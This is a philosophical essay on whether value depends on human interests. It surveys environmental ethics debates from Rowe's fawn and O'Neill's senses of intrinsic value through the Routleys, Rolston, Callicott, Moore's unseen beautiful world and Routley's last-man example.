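# Does Value Exist Independently of Human Interests?

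## What would it mean for value to be independent of human interests?

Value theory is the branch of philosophy that asks what is good or bad, and what makes it so. One of its oldest disputes is over whether value depends on human beings. Some philosophers think things are good or bad only because of what they do for people, or because people care about them. Others think some things would be good or bad even if no human gained, lost or noticed anything. The dispute sharpened in the early 1970s with the rise of environmental ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics*, the field began as a challenge to anthropocentrism. Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh (2022), in *Nonhuman Value*, define ethical anthropocentrism as the view that only humans are valuable for their own sake. They reject this view and find that it is still commonplace.

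The answer also matters for whether to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. If value does not depend on humans, someone could argue for building AGI because of the good it might create, even if people got none of it. Otherwise, any argument for building it has to be based on what it would do for people.

### One animal's pain

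In 1979 the philosopher William Rowe, writing about the existence of God, described a case that isolates the issue well. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a distant forest and starts a fire, which traps a fawn and burns it horribly. The fawn lies in agony for several days before it dies. Philosophers of religion still argue about the case. *The Fawn That Never Was* (2026) argues that it is difficult because the fawn is unknown to us, so nobody can justify its suffering by the effect on people.

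Most people who hear the story think that something bad happened in that forest. Someone who replies that the badness must depend on humans could mean any of four things:

- Human attitudes make things valuable. The fawn's pain is bad because people disapprove of pain like that, including pain they never hear about.
- Only human states have value for their own sake. This pain occurs in a deer, so it is not bad in itself.
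- Only what benefits humans has value, and only what harms them is bad. The fire harmed no human, so nothing bad happened.
- Value needs some mind, human or not. The fawn has a mind, so its pain can be bad. The loss of the tree, considered alone, cannot.

Human attitudes could make things valuable even if the things valued are neither human states nor benefits to humans. In *The Varieties of Intrinsic Value*, O'Neill (1992) examines the idea that value comes from human attitudes by imagining an emotivist, someone who thinks that moral utterances state no facts and merely express the speaker's attitudes. She can approve of rain forests continuing to exist after humans are extinct, or of a world in which humans never appeared.

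O'Neill's reasoning suggests that the emotivist's forest need not contain a mind of any kind, since she can approve of mindless things too. Callicott, in *Intrinsic Value in Nature*, starts from a similar view of where value comes from and writes that without valuing subjects nothing would be valuable. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the emotivist judges the empty forest by the attitudes she has now, while Callicott asks what value there would be if nobody were around to hold any attitudes.

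A moralist might think that wisdom and virtue in human beings are the only good things, and that they would stay good even if everyone came to despise them. On this view, only human states have value, but human attitudes do not give them that value. Value also need not consist in benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of a villain whose health is good for him, though one may still insist that it is bad that he is healthy. Philosophers distinguish what is "good for" a particular being from what is "good simpliciter", meaning good, period. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory*, "good for" sentences about a person are usually claims about that person's welfare, while goodness simpliciter is what traditional utilitarians have in mind when they call pleasure good.

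Something can benefit people regardless of their attitudes toward it. Citrus fruit protected sailors from scurvy whether or not they believed in it. The thing that benefits people also need not be a human state. Theunissen, in *Against the Fundamentality of GOOD*, defends the slogan "good is good for" and identifies excellence with benefit. On this view, an excellent novel owes its value to the good that reading it can do people, but the value belongs to the novel, not to a state of its readers. The slogan also leaves open who the beneficiaries are. If they include deer, a fawn's pain is bad because it is bad for the fawn. Philosophers still dispute whether every valuable thing must be good for someone. Abma surveys the arguments in *Good‐For and Good‐Simpliciter*, including the option that both good-for and good-simpliciter exist.

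That leaves the claim that value needs some mind. It can be true even if every claim about humans in particular is false. Someone who thinks that pain is bad wherever it occurs, and that nothing except pleasure and pain is good or bad, accepts the claim about minds and rejects the claims about humans. But humans have minds, so anyone who confines value to human states or human benefits has more or less accepted that value needs a mind, unless they also find value in the life of a permanently unconscious human body.

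The word "interests" is also ambiguous. A being's interests are whatever makes its life go better or worse, which may have little to do with what it takes an interest in. In O'Neill's example, a gardener can say that detergent spray is "good for greenfly", meaning that it gets rid of them, or that mild winters are, meaning that the insects flourish. The second claim is true regardless of what the gardener wants or feels. So in one modest sense plenty of things are good or bad independently of humans, though O'Neill adds that the gardener can know all this and still use the spray. The harder question is whether any of these things is good or bad simpliciter, rather than only good or bad for some being.

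### Three meanings of "intrinsic value"

In much of the literature, the question is whether nature, animals, or anything nonhuman has "intrinsic value". O'Neill distinguishes three senses of the phrase, and many arguments go wrong because they switch from one sense to another.

Value independent of human interests most commonly means non-instrumental value, the value a thing has for its own sake and not only as a means to something else. Callicott describes how Edwin Pister, a California fishery biologist, worked for years to save several desert fishes, including the Devil's Hole pupfish. The fishes were thumb-sized and of no conceivable use to anglers, and colleagues kept asking him what good the pupfish was. For a while he tried to answer in their terms, suggesting that its kidney, which copes with water several times saltier than the sea, might be useful in medicine. Then he found a better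 reply: "What good are you?" Few people think they would lose their worth if they stopped being useful.

G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher whose *Principia Ethica* appeared in 1903, used "intrinsic value" in a narrower sense, for value that depends solely on the intrinsic nature of the thing that has it. O'Neill takes a thing's intrinsic nature to mean its non-relational properties, the ones it would keep whatever else did or did not exist. Moore's test for intrinsic value was to imagine the thing existing in complete isolation and ask whether its existence would be good.

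The remaining sense of intrinsic value is objective value, which a thing has whether or not anyone values it. Someone who says a forest has intrinsic value in this sense is taking a position in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and what could make them true. That position is about the status of the forest's value, while Pister's reply was about what deserves protection.

O'Neill criticizes an argument about rare species that confuses two senses of "intrinsic value". In environmental ethics, the argument goes, natural things have intrinsic value; rarity is a relation between a thing and other things, so it cannot give anything intrinsic value; therefore rarity has no place in environmental ethics. The conclusion does not follow, because the first premise is about non-instrumental value and the second is about intrinsic value in Moore's sense, which depends only on a thing's non-relational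 properties. Somebody can prize a flower for its rarity without wanting to use it for anything.

The value of wilderness can depend on humans without serving them. John Muir opposed damming the Hetch Hetchy valley on the ground that wild mountain parks should bear no marks of human work. If a valley is valuable because people have left it alone, its value depends on a relation to people, namely their absence, but it need not be valuable because it is useful to them. "Independent of humans" is therefore too vague unless one specifies the kind of dependence.

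Using separate terms has not helped much. O'Neill records that Callicott used "inherent value" for the non-instrumental kind and "intrinsic value" for the objective kind, while Paul Taylor, another environmental philosopher, did the reverse. Langton (2007) begins from Christine Korsgaard's related complaint that moral philosophers have confused the distinction between ends and means with the distinction between things that have value in themselves and things that get it from another source. Someone might treasure a wedding ring for itself, as an end, even though the ring gets its value from a marriage.

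### Where value comes from, and what has it

O'Neill's most useful distinction is between the source of value and its object. The source is what makes a thing valuable, which might be someone's attitudes or the nature of the thing itself. The object is the thing that has the value, such as a human life, an animal's pleasure or a forest. A view about what makes things valuable does not settle which things have value, or vice versa.

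Even if people do all the valuing, it does not follow that only people are valuable and everything else is a resource. Making that inference is the usual mistake. O'Neill finds this assumption in the historian Donald Worster, who divided people into those who think that value can exist independently of humans and those who see nature as a storehouse for human use. O'Neill's emotivist belongs to neither group. Baxter (1974), in *People or Penguins*, comes close to making the same inference. Writing about DDT, a pesticide that was harming penguins, Baxter said his criteria were "oriented to people, not penguins". One of his reasons was that questions of "ought" belong to the human mind and are meaningless when applied to a nonhuman situation. Even if that is so, it follows only that humans alone can ask what ought to happen to penguins, not that the answer must mention human benefit. Baxter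 also gave reasons that do not depend on this inference, such as that nobody could say how much each penguin should count, and those need separate answers.

Owe and colleagues describe "subject-based" moral theories, which start from the views that certain subjects hold, as a democracy starts from the votes of its citizens. Only humans vote, but one voter may care about ecosystems for their own sake, another may care about handkerchiefs in the same way, and both concerns count. The resulting policy comes from humans but can protect anything they care about.

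People also make the mistake of inferring the source of value from its object. Someone convinced that a forest matters for its own sake may conclude that its value must exist whether or not anyone recognizes it. Critics of environmental ethics have used the same inference to argue that nature has no intrinsic value, because if it did, values would be objective, which they consider indefensible. Both sides wrongly assume that intrinsic value requires objective value, since an emotivist can care about the forest for its own sake and deny that there are any objective values.

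Even if there are objective moral truths, it doesn't follow that nonhumans matter, because one of those truths could be that only human beings do. An environmentalist who showed that morality is objective would still need a separate argument that forests matter.

### Carbon and price

For value to be independent of human interests, its source would have to lie outside anyone's attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* explains this idea with a diamond that is made of carbon and worth $1000. What the diamond is made of doesn't depend on what people think, so if everybody thought it wasn't carbon, everybody would be wrong. But its price does depend on what people think, because if everybody thought it was worth more than $1000, it would be.

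Philosophers call a truth "stance-independent" when, like the fact about the carbon, it holds whatever anyone, real or hypothetical, believes, wants or approves of. Cuneo's *Moral Stance-Independence* uses "stance" to mean an attitude, "whether actual or counterfactual", and counts a fact as stance-independent, roughly, if its full explanation mentions no such attitude. Counterfactual attitudes matter because, on some theories, goodness is whatever an ideally informed and impartial observer would approve of. On such a theory, the fawn's pain could be bad even if no such observer ever existed, much as grass, in O'Neill's comparison, stays green in a kingdom of the blind. But its badness would still be stance-dependent, because explaining what it consisted in would require mentioning how an observer would respond. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true and that their truth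 is stance-independent. Moral anti-realists deny this, in several conflicting ways.

Many writers say "mind-independent" instead, but that term is ambiguous because pain exists only in minds. If "mind-dependent" just means that a thing would not exist without a mind, then the badness of the fawn's pain is trivially mind-dependent, and this leaves open whether anyone's opinion makes it bad. Owe and colleagues note in a footnote that suffering is subjective in a different sense from a moral view. The two senses lead philosophers to classify the same theory in opposite ways. Korsgaard, in *Aristotle and Kant on the Source of Value*, counts hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain bad, as a kind of subjectivism because it identifies the good by reference to a psychological state. Owe and colleagues put followers of the hedonist Jeremy Bentham on the opposite side,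 because a Benthamite can say that suffering is simply bad and that anyone who disagrees is mistaken.

Elizabeth Tropman has proposed a definition of moral objectivity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. Roughly, a moral fact about a thing is objective if it does not depend only on a real or hypothetical agent's belief or feeling that the thing has the moral property, or on such an agent's feelings about the thing itself. Utilitarianism counts as objective by this definition, even though it bases morality on happiness, because whether an act is right depends partly on how much happiness the alternatives would have produced, which is not a matter of anyone's attitude to the act.

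Pain is a harder case for the definition. If the fawn's pain is bad only because the fawn hates it, its badness seems to depend on an attitude, unless the hating is part of the pain and therefore part of what is being judged. Either way, the attitude is the fawn's, so the badness would be human-independent, meaning that it depends on no human interest or attitude. It would not be mind-independent in the strict sense, because it could not exist in a world that never contained a mind.

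### Six positions

A grid can show how the source and object of value combine. The rows cover whether value depends on anyone's stance, and the columns cover what can have value for its own sake.

| | Humans only | All sentient beings | Anything at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stance-independent** | Kant, on a traditional reading | Bentham's hedonism | Moore |
| **Stance-dependent** | Baxter | Hare's prescriptivism, extended to animals | Callicott |

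Immanuel Kant called rational beings, not humans as such, "objective ends". His argument begins from the fact that each rational being regards its own existence as an end, and Callicott thinks that this yields at best a working substitute for objective value. Baxter's remarks about "ought" fit most naturally in the bottom row, though he was writing about pollution policy and did not set out a metaethics. R. M. Hare, a twentieth-century British philosopher, analysed moral judgments as commands that the speaker is willing to universalise. Someone who accepts that analysis, and is willing to universalise a command against causing pain to any creature able to feel it, belongs in the middle of the bottom row. "Anything at all" means only that nothing is ruled out in advance. Moore did not think that everything was valuable, and according to O'Neill he allowed a world without humans very little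 value.

The fawn's pain can be bad in itself in either row, except in the left-hand column. The row determines whether everyone could be wrong about it. Suppose all of humanity came to think that burnt deer do not matter. For Bentham, they would simply be mistaken, as they could be about the carbon. A philosopher in the bottom row can call them mistaken only by the standard of some attitude, perhaps the one she holds now or the one they would hold if they knew more about what the fawn went through.

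## Must value serve human interests because humans do the valuing?

Suppose that things are valuable only because someone values them, as the philosophers in the bottom row of that table believe. The only creatures known to argue about what is valuable are human. Many people conclude that value must come down to whatever serves human interests, and that no other view makes sense. Routley and Routley, in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, tried to work out what argument could lead there. Richard and Val Routley, who later took the surnames Sylvan and Plumwood, had not seen anyone state it in full, so in 1979 they supplied the premises themselves:

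1. The preferences of valuers determine what is valuable.
2. The interests of valuers determine their preferences.
3. Valuers are humans.
4. Therefore, human interests determine what is valuable.

"Determine" has to mean "settle completely". Hardly anyone would deny that human interests have some influence on what is valuable, and that weaker claim allows that other things could influence it too. On the stronger reading, the argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to find a false premise.

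The premise that preferences determine value needs repair, because people sometimes prefer what they think is worse. Someone can choose to watch a quiz show while believing that reading a novel would be better. Routley and Routley therefore replace preferences with the value rankings of "appropriate" valuers. A moral realist will still object that nobody's ranking makes anything valuable. But the Routleys accept a version of the repaired premise themselves, since in their theory values depend on the rankings of ideal valuers, who need not exist. They still think the argument fails, so their criticism should interest people who believe that value comes from attitudes.

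The premise that valuers are humans is doubtful too, since newborn babies do not rank anything and some animals may. But replacing "humans" with "persons" or "sentient animals" only changes the conclusion to "value serves persons" or "value serves sentient animals". Whoever the valuers are, the premise that ties preferences to interests makes their own interests the measure of value.

### Selfish people and selfish species

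Most philosophers reject the familiar argument that everybody is selfish. According to this argument, people who choose freely do what they prefer, and their preferences always reflect their own interests, so they always act in their own interests. Most philosophers object that a preference belongs to the person who has it but need not be about that person. When a mother goes hungry so that her child can eat, she acts on her own preference, which is for the child to eat.

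Routley and Routley point out that the argument about value has the same structure as the argument for egoism, with the human species in place of the individual. They find it curious that philosophers who dismiss the egoist argument still find the group version convincing. A group can set its own priorities without setting them for its own benefit.

Small groups that do this are easy to find, and the Routleys mention resistance movements and environmental campaigns. They admit that examples involving the whole species are more controversial. Their example is that some people favor restraint even though having plenty of oil, fish and whale meat now is in humans' selfish interest. This example is rather weak, since restraint also leaves more for later generations.

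The Devil's Hole pupfish is a better example. Pister and his allies took its case to the United States Supreme Court and won against agricultural businesses that were pumping groundwater for irrigation. Callicott cites David Ehrenfeld's observation that the rarest species generally have the least ecological influence, and concludes that the biosphere would serve people just as well without the pupfish. If Callicott is right, some people ranked the fish's survival above water that other people could use, even though no one, then or later, stood to gain much from its survival.

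### What the campaigner gets out of it

Someone who still thinks that interests determine preferences will say that Pister must have been getting something out of it. The Routleys answer with the case of an environmentalist who works to save a wilderness he never expects to see. To make the case clearer, suppose a retired bus driver gives her savings and her weekends to a campaign for a wilderness on another continent. She is too ill to travel, she has no children, and she wants the place closed to visitors forever. In the ordinary sense of "interests", meaning whatever makes her life go better or worse, the campaign seems to harm her interests more than it serves them.

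The usual reply is that the campaigner has an interest in the wilderness, or that she benefits from just knowing it is there. But this changes what "interests" means. If her interests include whatever she happens to value, the premise that her interests determine what she values is true by definition, but the conclusion becomes the platitude that what valuers value determines what is valuable. Nobody could use that platitude to show that a dam should go ahead because it would benefit people. If "interests" keeps its ordinary meaning, the conclusion is as strong as its defenders want, but the campaigner is a counterexample to the premise. Routley and Routley think the argument seems plausible only because people accept the premise in the broad sense of "interests" and then read the conclusion in the ordinary one.

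If the campaigner enjoys knowing that the wilderness is safe, it is because she already cares about the wilderness. She would refuse a drug that gave her the same satisfaction while the wilderness was bulldozed, which is hard to explain if satisfaction was what she wanted.

A more sophisticated defense appeals to some theories of welfare, according to which a person's life goes better whenever the world matches her preferences, even if she never finds out. On such a theory, saving the wilderness benefits the campaigner, and the defense doesn't change the meaning of any word. But the theory says that saving the wilderness is in her interest because she prefers it, while the argument works only if she prefers it because it is in her interest. The theory also doesn't limit what she can prefer, so she could equally well care about deer, deserts or her own bank balance.

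Sapontzis avoids some of this trouble in *The Nature of the Value of Nature* by distinguishing three kinds of value. Things have "personal" value when they are the objects of self-interested feelings, "sympathetic" value when they are the objects of feelings about the suffering or happiness of others, and "ideal" value when they are the objects of feelings like respect and admiration. The wilderness might have all three for the campaigner, but only its personal value has much to do with her interests in the ordinary sense.

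One can also keep the usual meaning of "interests" and count more benefits under it. Bryan Norton, an environmental philosopher, argues that if people took a broad and long enough view of human interests, they would protect nature just as they would if they valued it for its own sake. He includes the needs of future generations, the beauty of natural places, and even the chance to become a better person by observing other species.

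Callicott is willing to suppose that everything worth protecting is also good for people, and asks whether that would matter. Abraham Lincoln could have told slave owners that hired labor was cheaper, since an employer can lay workers off in slack seasons and doesn't have to pay anyone to catch runaways. Even if that argument had ended slavery, it would have been the wrong reason to end it. Similarly, the benefit to people wouldn't have to be why something was worth protecting. Callicott adds, following Warwick Fox, that the reason for protecting something affects who has to justify themselves. A timber company has to show why it should be allowed to cut a forest that matters for its own sake, but if the forest matters only for its uses, objectors have to show why the company should leave it standing.

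### What are useful things useful for?

Some people reach the same conclusion by elimination. They think value either consists in serving human interests or exists entirely apart from valuers, who would need some mysterious sense to detect it. They find the second option incredible, so they accept the first. Routley and Routley reply that the first option also has a problem, and that there are other options.

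The problem is an old one, which they trace to Aristotle. Suppose that things are valuable only as means to some goal. A forge is useful for making shovels, shovels are useful for growing food, and food keeps people healthy and happy. Is it valuable that people are healthy and happy? There are three possible answers:

- It is valuable, but only as a means to something further. Then the same question arises about the further thing, and the series has to stop somewhere if anything in it is to be worth having.
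- It is valuable, and not merely as a means. Then some value is non-instrumental after all.
- It is not valuable. Then calling a shovel valuable only reports what shovels tend to bring about, and the Routleys compare this to reporting that something tends to produce rust.

So anyone who explains value by usefulness has to treat at least one thing as valuable for its own sake. The argument is good, but it leaves open what that thing is. Someone who thinks only human welfare is good for its own sake can accept every step. Callicott accepts the argument but notes that it doesn't establish that the value of ends is part of their own nature. If there are tools, there must be ends, but they might be ends only because someone values them as ends.

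The Routleys acknowledge that someone could attribute non-instrumental value only to humans, but they reply that this person can no longer call such value incoherent and must explain why only humans have it. The explanation would have to identify a feature that all properly functioning humans have, that nothing else has, and that is important enough to justify treating everything without it as a mere instrument. The Routleys consider about thirty candidates and reject them all. Language use fails because babies lack it, and consciousness fails because many animals have it. They also ask why reasoning should be the test for moral consideration when the ability to mix concrete is a more conspicuous feature of modern society.

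An explanation of this kind can also undermine itself. The philosopher John Passmore held that things are valuable insofar as they serve human interests, and explained the special value of humans by the civilization they produce. But civilization can explain why humans are valuable only if it is valuable for some reason other than serving human interests.

Someone might say that the value of human welfare is basic and has no further explanation. It would be unfair to dismiss the view for that reason alone, since people who think that all pain is bad in itself also leave their claim unexplained. The stronger objection is that human pain and the fawn's pain seem bad for the same reason, so anyone who counts only human pain has to say what the difference is.

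The Routleys' other option falls between treating value as usefulness and treating it as independent of all valuers, much like the position of O'Neill's emotivist. The campaigner can value the wilderness for itself even if its value depends on whether somebody, real or ideal, would rank it highly.

### Finding value or conferring it

Callicott treats "value" as a verb first and a noun second. Things are valuable because subjects value them, much as things are desirable because subjects desire them. A thing has value for its own sake when someone values it for its own sake. People can still give each other reasons to value things. If a gardener is about to smash a cracked pitcher and dig the pieces into her soil, a friend can point out that it would still hold dried flowers. Abolitionists gave people more serious reasons to value enslaved people as ends. Philosophers call value that humans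 generate "anthropogenic", to distinguish it from "anthropocentric" value, which centers on humans. Callicott thinks the pupfish's value is anthropogenic but not anthropocentric.

Holmes Rolston, another early figure in environmental ethics, thinks this still gives humans too much credit. *Are Values in Nature Subjective or Objective?* (Rolston, 1982) starts from William James's remark that the value and meaning people find in the world are "pure gifts of the spectator's mind". Rolston considers several ways this might be true. Valuing nature could be like an allergy, since pollen makes people sneeze even though that isn't what pollen is for. It could be like picking up the one piece of driftwood on a beach that happens to suit your taste. Or it could be like fire, with nature supplying the fuel and consciousness the spark.

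Rolston thinks that each comparison fits some cases, but that none fits the main ones. The energy in a blackberry was there before anyone enjoyed the taste, because the plant had already captured it from sunlight. Valuing can also be mistaken in a way that a gift could not. Rolston imagines admiring the moon through evening mist and then finding that it is the disc of a microwave antenna. The experience turns out to have been false and can't be recovered.

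These examples show that people value things in response to what is there, and Callicott can agree. A person who values the moon does not thereby value an antenna, and the energy in a blackberry can exist before anyone eats it without already being valuable. Rolston needs a case in which something is valuable without any conscious being valuing it, and his best candidates are plants. A trillium, a woodland flower, grows, repairs itself and reproduces according to its genetic information. He thinks walkers who step around it to let it live are agreeing with a defense that the plant was already making.

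Ernest Partridge and Rolston debate this question in *Values in Nature*. Partridge holds that value is a relation between a thing and an evaluator, who must be at least sentient because nothing can matter to a being that feels nothing. He compares value to sweetness. Sugar has the same chemistry whether or not anyone eats it, but it isn't sweet until someone tastes it. Evaluators still don't invent value, just as people who taste sugar don't invent its sweetness. They also don't have to benefit from what they value. Someone can commend Jones for being kind to Smith without gaining anything from the kindness.

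Rolston calls this a "light-in-the-refrigerator" theory, on which nothing inside has value until someone opens the door. He thinks Partridge has confused the discovery of value with its existence. He concedes that nothing matters *to* a plant, but says that a great deal matters *for* it. Sunlight and nutrients benefit a failing tree, and "benefit" is a value word in every other context.

Partridge replies that changing the oil benefits a car. Lifeless things can also maintain themselves. A desert lake with no outlet helps stabilize its own level, because more water evaporates as it fills and spreads, and less evaporates as it shrinks. If maintaining itself gives a plant interests, it is hard to see why the Great Salt Lake has none.

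Rolston has a fair answer to this, though he makes little use of it in the exchange. Natural selection favored trees with certain defenses because the defenses helped them survive and reproduce. Lakes are not shaped by selection in this way. A car's parts have functions only because someone designed the car, and Rolston says that a car has only the good its owners confer on it. So sunlight can literally be good for a tree.

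This doesn't show that the tree's flourishing is good without qualification, and O'Neill's example didn't show that for greenfly either. Paul Taylor, whom Callicott quotes, saw the same difficulty with plants.

Each of the three concedes something to the others. Rolston accepts that some values, such as aesthetic experience, exist only with consciousness. He also accepts that no argument can defeat a determined subjectivist, though he suspects such people of falling back on a definition. Partridge agrees with Rolston that evaluators discover values. He also accepts Rolston's description of a lightning strike as a "disvalue for" the tree, as long as nobody forgets how this differs from a death that matters to the one who dies. He thinks much of their disagreement is about words.

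Callicott concedes more to Rolston than Partridge does. He finds it plausible that a plant can value itself without being conscious, because he thinks of valuing as an act directed at something, not as a feeling. For example, a philanderer may not realize that he loves his wife until she leaves him. But Callicott objects that self-valuing covers only individual organisms, while conservationists mostly worry about species, oceans and ecosystems, which don't value themselves. Humans can still value these for their own sake.

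In *My Reply*, Callicott also claims that Rolston agrees with him without admitting it. If trees have value because they value themselves, then value still needs a valuer, and Rolston has only enlarged the class of valuers. This is a reasonable reading of what Rolston writes about organisms. It fits the 1982 paper less well, because there Rolston also finds value in crystals, rivers and mountains, which he does not describe as valuing anything. Callicott also leaves aside the separate notion of "systemic value" that Rolston later used for ecosystems.

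Callicott and Partridge both think that value needs a valuer, but neither thinks that it has to serve the valuer. They accept something close to the Routleys' repaired premise about rankings and reject the conclusion about human interests, as the Routleys said a person could.

### Valuers who are not human

The remaining premise is that only humans value things. Norton endorses it in a passage that Rolston quotes: "Only the humans are valuing agents". It is plausible if valuing means making a judgment that one could defend to somebody else, though babies can't do that either. But in a weaker sense, a cat values cream and having her back scratched, an example that Rolston borrows from the philosopher David Prall. Valuing cream in this sense doesn't require a concept of cream.

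Sapontzis would say that things have value only for beings that can experience. Unpolluted water has value for the birds that use it, even though they know nothing about pollution, because it keeps them healthy and they feel better for it. The grass on the bank also needs the water, and a car needs oil, but the water has no value for the grass and the oil has none for the car, because neither grass nor cars experience anything.

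Routley and Routley observe that science fiction writers describe intelligent, sensitive aliens, and raise moral questions about how humans and aliens should treat each other, without contradicting themselves. So the concept of a valuer is not limited to one species, whether or not aliens exist. The argument was meant to prove that no alternative to human interests is even coherent. It cannot prove that if humans are the only valuers merely because no others have been found.

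Whether a machine could be a valuer depends on which account is right. For Partridge and Sapontzis, nothing could matter to a machine that felt nothing, even if it looked after itself carefully. For Callicott, valuing requires an act directed at something but not an experience of it, so a machine without feelings might qualify. Rolston counts anything "able to produce or defend values" as a valuer, which seems like it could include machines, but he also says that artifacts have only the good their owners give them. He was thinking of cars, and it is less clear what he should say about a machine with aims its owner never gave it.

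If value comes from rankings, admitting other valuers creates a problem, because different valuers' rankings may conflict. A beetle infestation is bad for a tree and good for the woodpeckers that eat the beetles. Aliens might prize an atmosphere that would poison people. The repaired premise referred to "appropriate" valuers, so what has value now depends on which valuers are appropriate. Someone who wants to count only humans can no longer justify this by saying that humans are the only valuers.

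## Could anything be good in a world with no one in it?

People, cats and birds often value different things. To find out whether value depends on any of them, philosophers have imagined places where nobody exists and asked whether anything there could be good.

Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought that nothing could be good in a world with no one in it. In *The Methods of Ethics* he considered the things people commonly call good, other than the qualities of human beings. On reflection, he wrote, none of them seems good apart from its relation to human existence, "or at least to some consciousness or feeling". His main example was beauty. He thought that people who call beauty objective mean only that one standard of beauty holds for all minds. He claimed that nobody would think it rational to produce beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate.

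Sidgwick knew that people sometimes seem to pursue beauty and knowledge for their own sake. An artist can work for years without thinking about who will see the result, and a scholar can care more about the growth of knowledge than about who has it. He replied that people who saw the alternatives clearly would agree that beauty and knowledge are worth seeking only as far as they make people happier or human life more excellent. This view can account for the fawn's pain because, as Sidgwick noted, most utilitarians include animals' pleasure and pain in the happiness they aim at, but it would have trouble explaining the value of a waterfall that nobody will ever see, if such a waterfall has any.

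### Moore's two worlds

Moore quotes Sidgwick's claim in Chapter III of *Principia Ethica* and replies that he does consider it rational to produce beauty that nobody will see. He asks the reader to imagine two worlds. In one, mountains, rivers, trees, sunsets and stars go together so well that each adds to the beauty of the whole. The other is "simply one heap of filth", made of whatever disgusts us most. No human being has ever lived in either world or ever could, so nobody will enjoy the beauty or hate the filth. Moore still thinks it would be better for the beautiful world to exist, and that we should do what we could to produce it rather than the other.

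Moore claims only that we would have a duty to make the world more beautiful if we could achieve nothing better. He admits that in any real choice our actions might affect conscious beings, and that some of those effects will always matter more than beauty alone. One imaginary case is still enough for his argument against Sidgwick, who said that beauty never counts apart from its relation to somebody. Moore also concludes that if the beautiful world is better even when nobody sees it, then when people do enjoy it, its existence adds value beyond that of their enjoyment.

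Moore rules out human beings but says nothing about animals. A reader who imagines otters in the rivers and nothing alive in the filth has a reason other than beauty to prefer the beautiful world, so a fair test should leave out animals too. Moore also builds the ugly world from whatever disgusts us most. Rotting meat disgusts people partly because eating it could make them ill, but it can't make anyone ill in a world with no one to eat it. It would be harder to feel strongly about the choice if the alternative to the mountains were a plain of gray gravel.

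Moore's definition of beauty raises another difficulty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), he defined the beautiful as whatever it is good in itself to contemplate with admiration. On this definition, calling the unseen world beautiful means that admiring it would be good. That doesn't imply that anything about the world is good when nobody admires it.

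### How much is unseen beauty worth?

Moore weakens his position considerably in Chapter VI of the same book, where he writes that the best things we know of are affection between people and the enjoyment of beautiful objects. He still thinks that beauty has some value when nobody is aware of it, but he agrees with Sidgwick that this value is "so small as to be negligible" compared with the value of being conscious of beauty.

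Moore later gave up the rest of this view. In *Ethics* (1912), he wrote that nothing seems to be good in itself unless it contains both some feeling and some other form of consciousness. In 1942 he said that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having some experience. He never became a hedonist, but he came to agree with Sidgwick about the empty world.

W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher who also believed in objective moral truths, told readers to contemplate any universe "from which you suppose mind entirely absent", in a passage O'Neill quotes. They would find nothing in it, Ross said, that they could call good in itself. Ross and the younger Moore both thought a thing could be good whatever anyone's attitude to it, and both tried to settle whether anything could be good without minds by imagining such a world and judging it. They reached opposite verdicts, and neither offered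 much to persuade somebody who judged differently.

Even if Ross is right about the empty universe, it doesn't follow that everything valuable is inside somebody's head. Under Moore's "principle of organic unities," a whole can be worth more or less than the sum of what its parts would be worth alone. Suppose a hiker admires a mountain. Let *a* be the value her admiration would have by itself and *b* the value the mountain's beauty would have by itself. Moore thinks that when she admires a mountain that really exists, there is a further value *c*, so the total is *a + b + c*. If *b* is zero, the mountain is worthless when nobody is looking, but its existence still adds *c* when she admires it. If she hallucinated the mountain, her admiration would be worth only *a*, even if she never found out.

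To defend the extra value, Moore imagines a person who spends eternity looking at wonderful scenery and talking to admirable friends, though neither the scenery nor the friends exist. Moore thinks a universe that contained only this person would be much worse than one in which the scenery and the friends were real. Part of the difference is that real friends would have valuable lives of their own. But Moore thinks the first universe would also be worse just because the person's beliefs would be false.

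Sidgwick held that value needs a mind, but a person can accept this without holding that only states of mind have value. Moore used the same point against Sidgwick's argument for hedonism, arguing that even if nothing could be good in a world without pleasure, things other than pleasure might make a world with pleasure better.

### The last man

Seventy years after *Principia Ethica*, Richard Routley came up with a similar case, apparently without Moore's in mind. The last person alive after the collapse of the world system destroys every living thing he can, animal or plant. We can suppose he does it painlessly. Routley thought the man's actions were wrong.

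Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, examines what the example was for and what it can prove. Routley used it to argue against a principle he thought central to Western ethics, that people should be free to do what they like as long as they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man obeys this principle, at least if "others" means other people, or if killing an animal painlessly doesn't count as harming it. The principle therefore implies that he does nothing wrong. Routley says he does act wrongly, and concludes that the principle is false.

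This argument is valid, and its controversial premise is that the last man acts wrongly. Don Mannison, who called himself a human chauvinist "for the time being", agreed that the principle permits the destruction but was not convinced that the destruction is wrong. He asked what anyone could say to a person who didn't share Routley's reaction. A survey might show that most people share it, but that wouldn't show that they were right.

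The example is also less directly about value than most later discussions suggest. Lamb points out that Routley's 1973 paper never mentions intrinsic value. An act can be wrong without destroying anything valuable. For example, it may be wrong to break a promise to a friend who has since died, even if breaking it makes nothing worse. In 1980 the Routleys added that the last man acts wrongly because he destroys things that have value. Lamb thinks that, at a minimum, the example shows many people that they already value parts of nature for their own sake, which may surprise them. This tells us what those people value, but they could still be mistaken.

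The example does rule out one easy explanation of the man's wrongdoing, that he is destroying something people could use. No people will come after him, and he can even arrange for the destruction to start after his own death. Stanley Benn, a colleague of Routley's, gave a similar example about art. He suggested that if the whole human species were certain to die next Christmas Day, anyone who cared about art would feel additional regret at the destruction of some outstanding works at the same time. Lamb doubts that many people share this intuition. People make paintings to be looked at, so perhaps it is easier to accept that a painting has lost its point once nobody can look at it.

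### What the last man leaves alive

In the original version the man kills animals, which makes it easy to condemn his act without supposing that anything could be good in a world without minds. A deer that he kills painlessly still loses the rest of its life, and if that life would have been happy, a utilitarian who counts animals' welfare can say that he has made the world worse. The original case is therefore a good test of whether value depends on humans, but not of whether it depends on minds.

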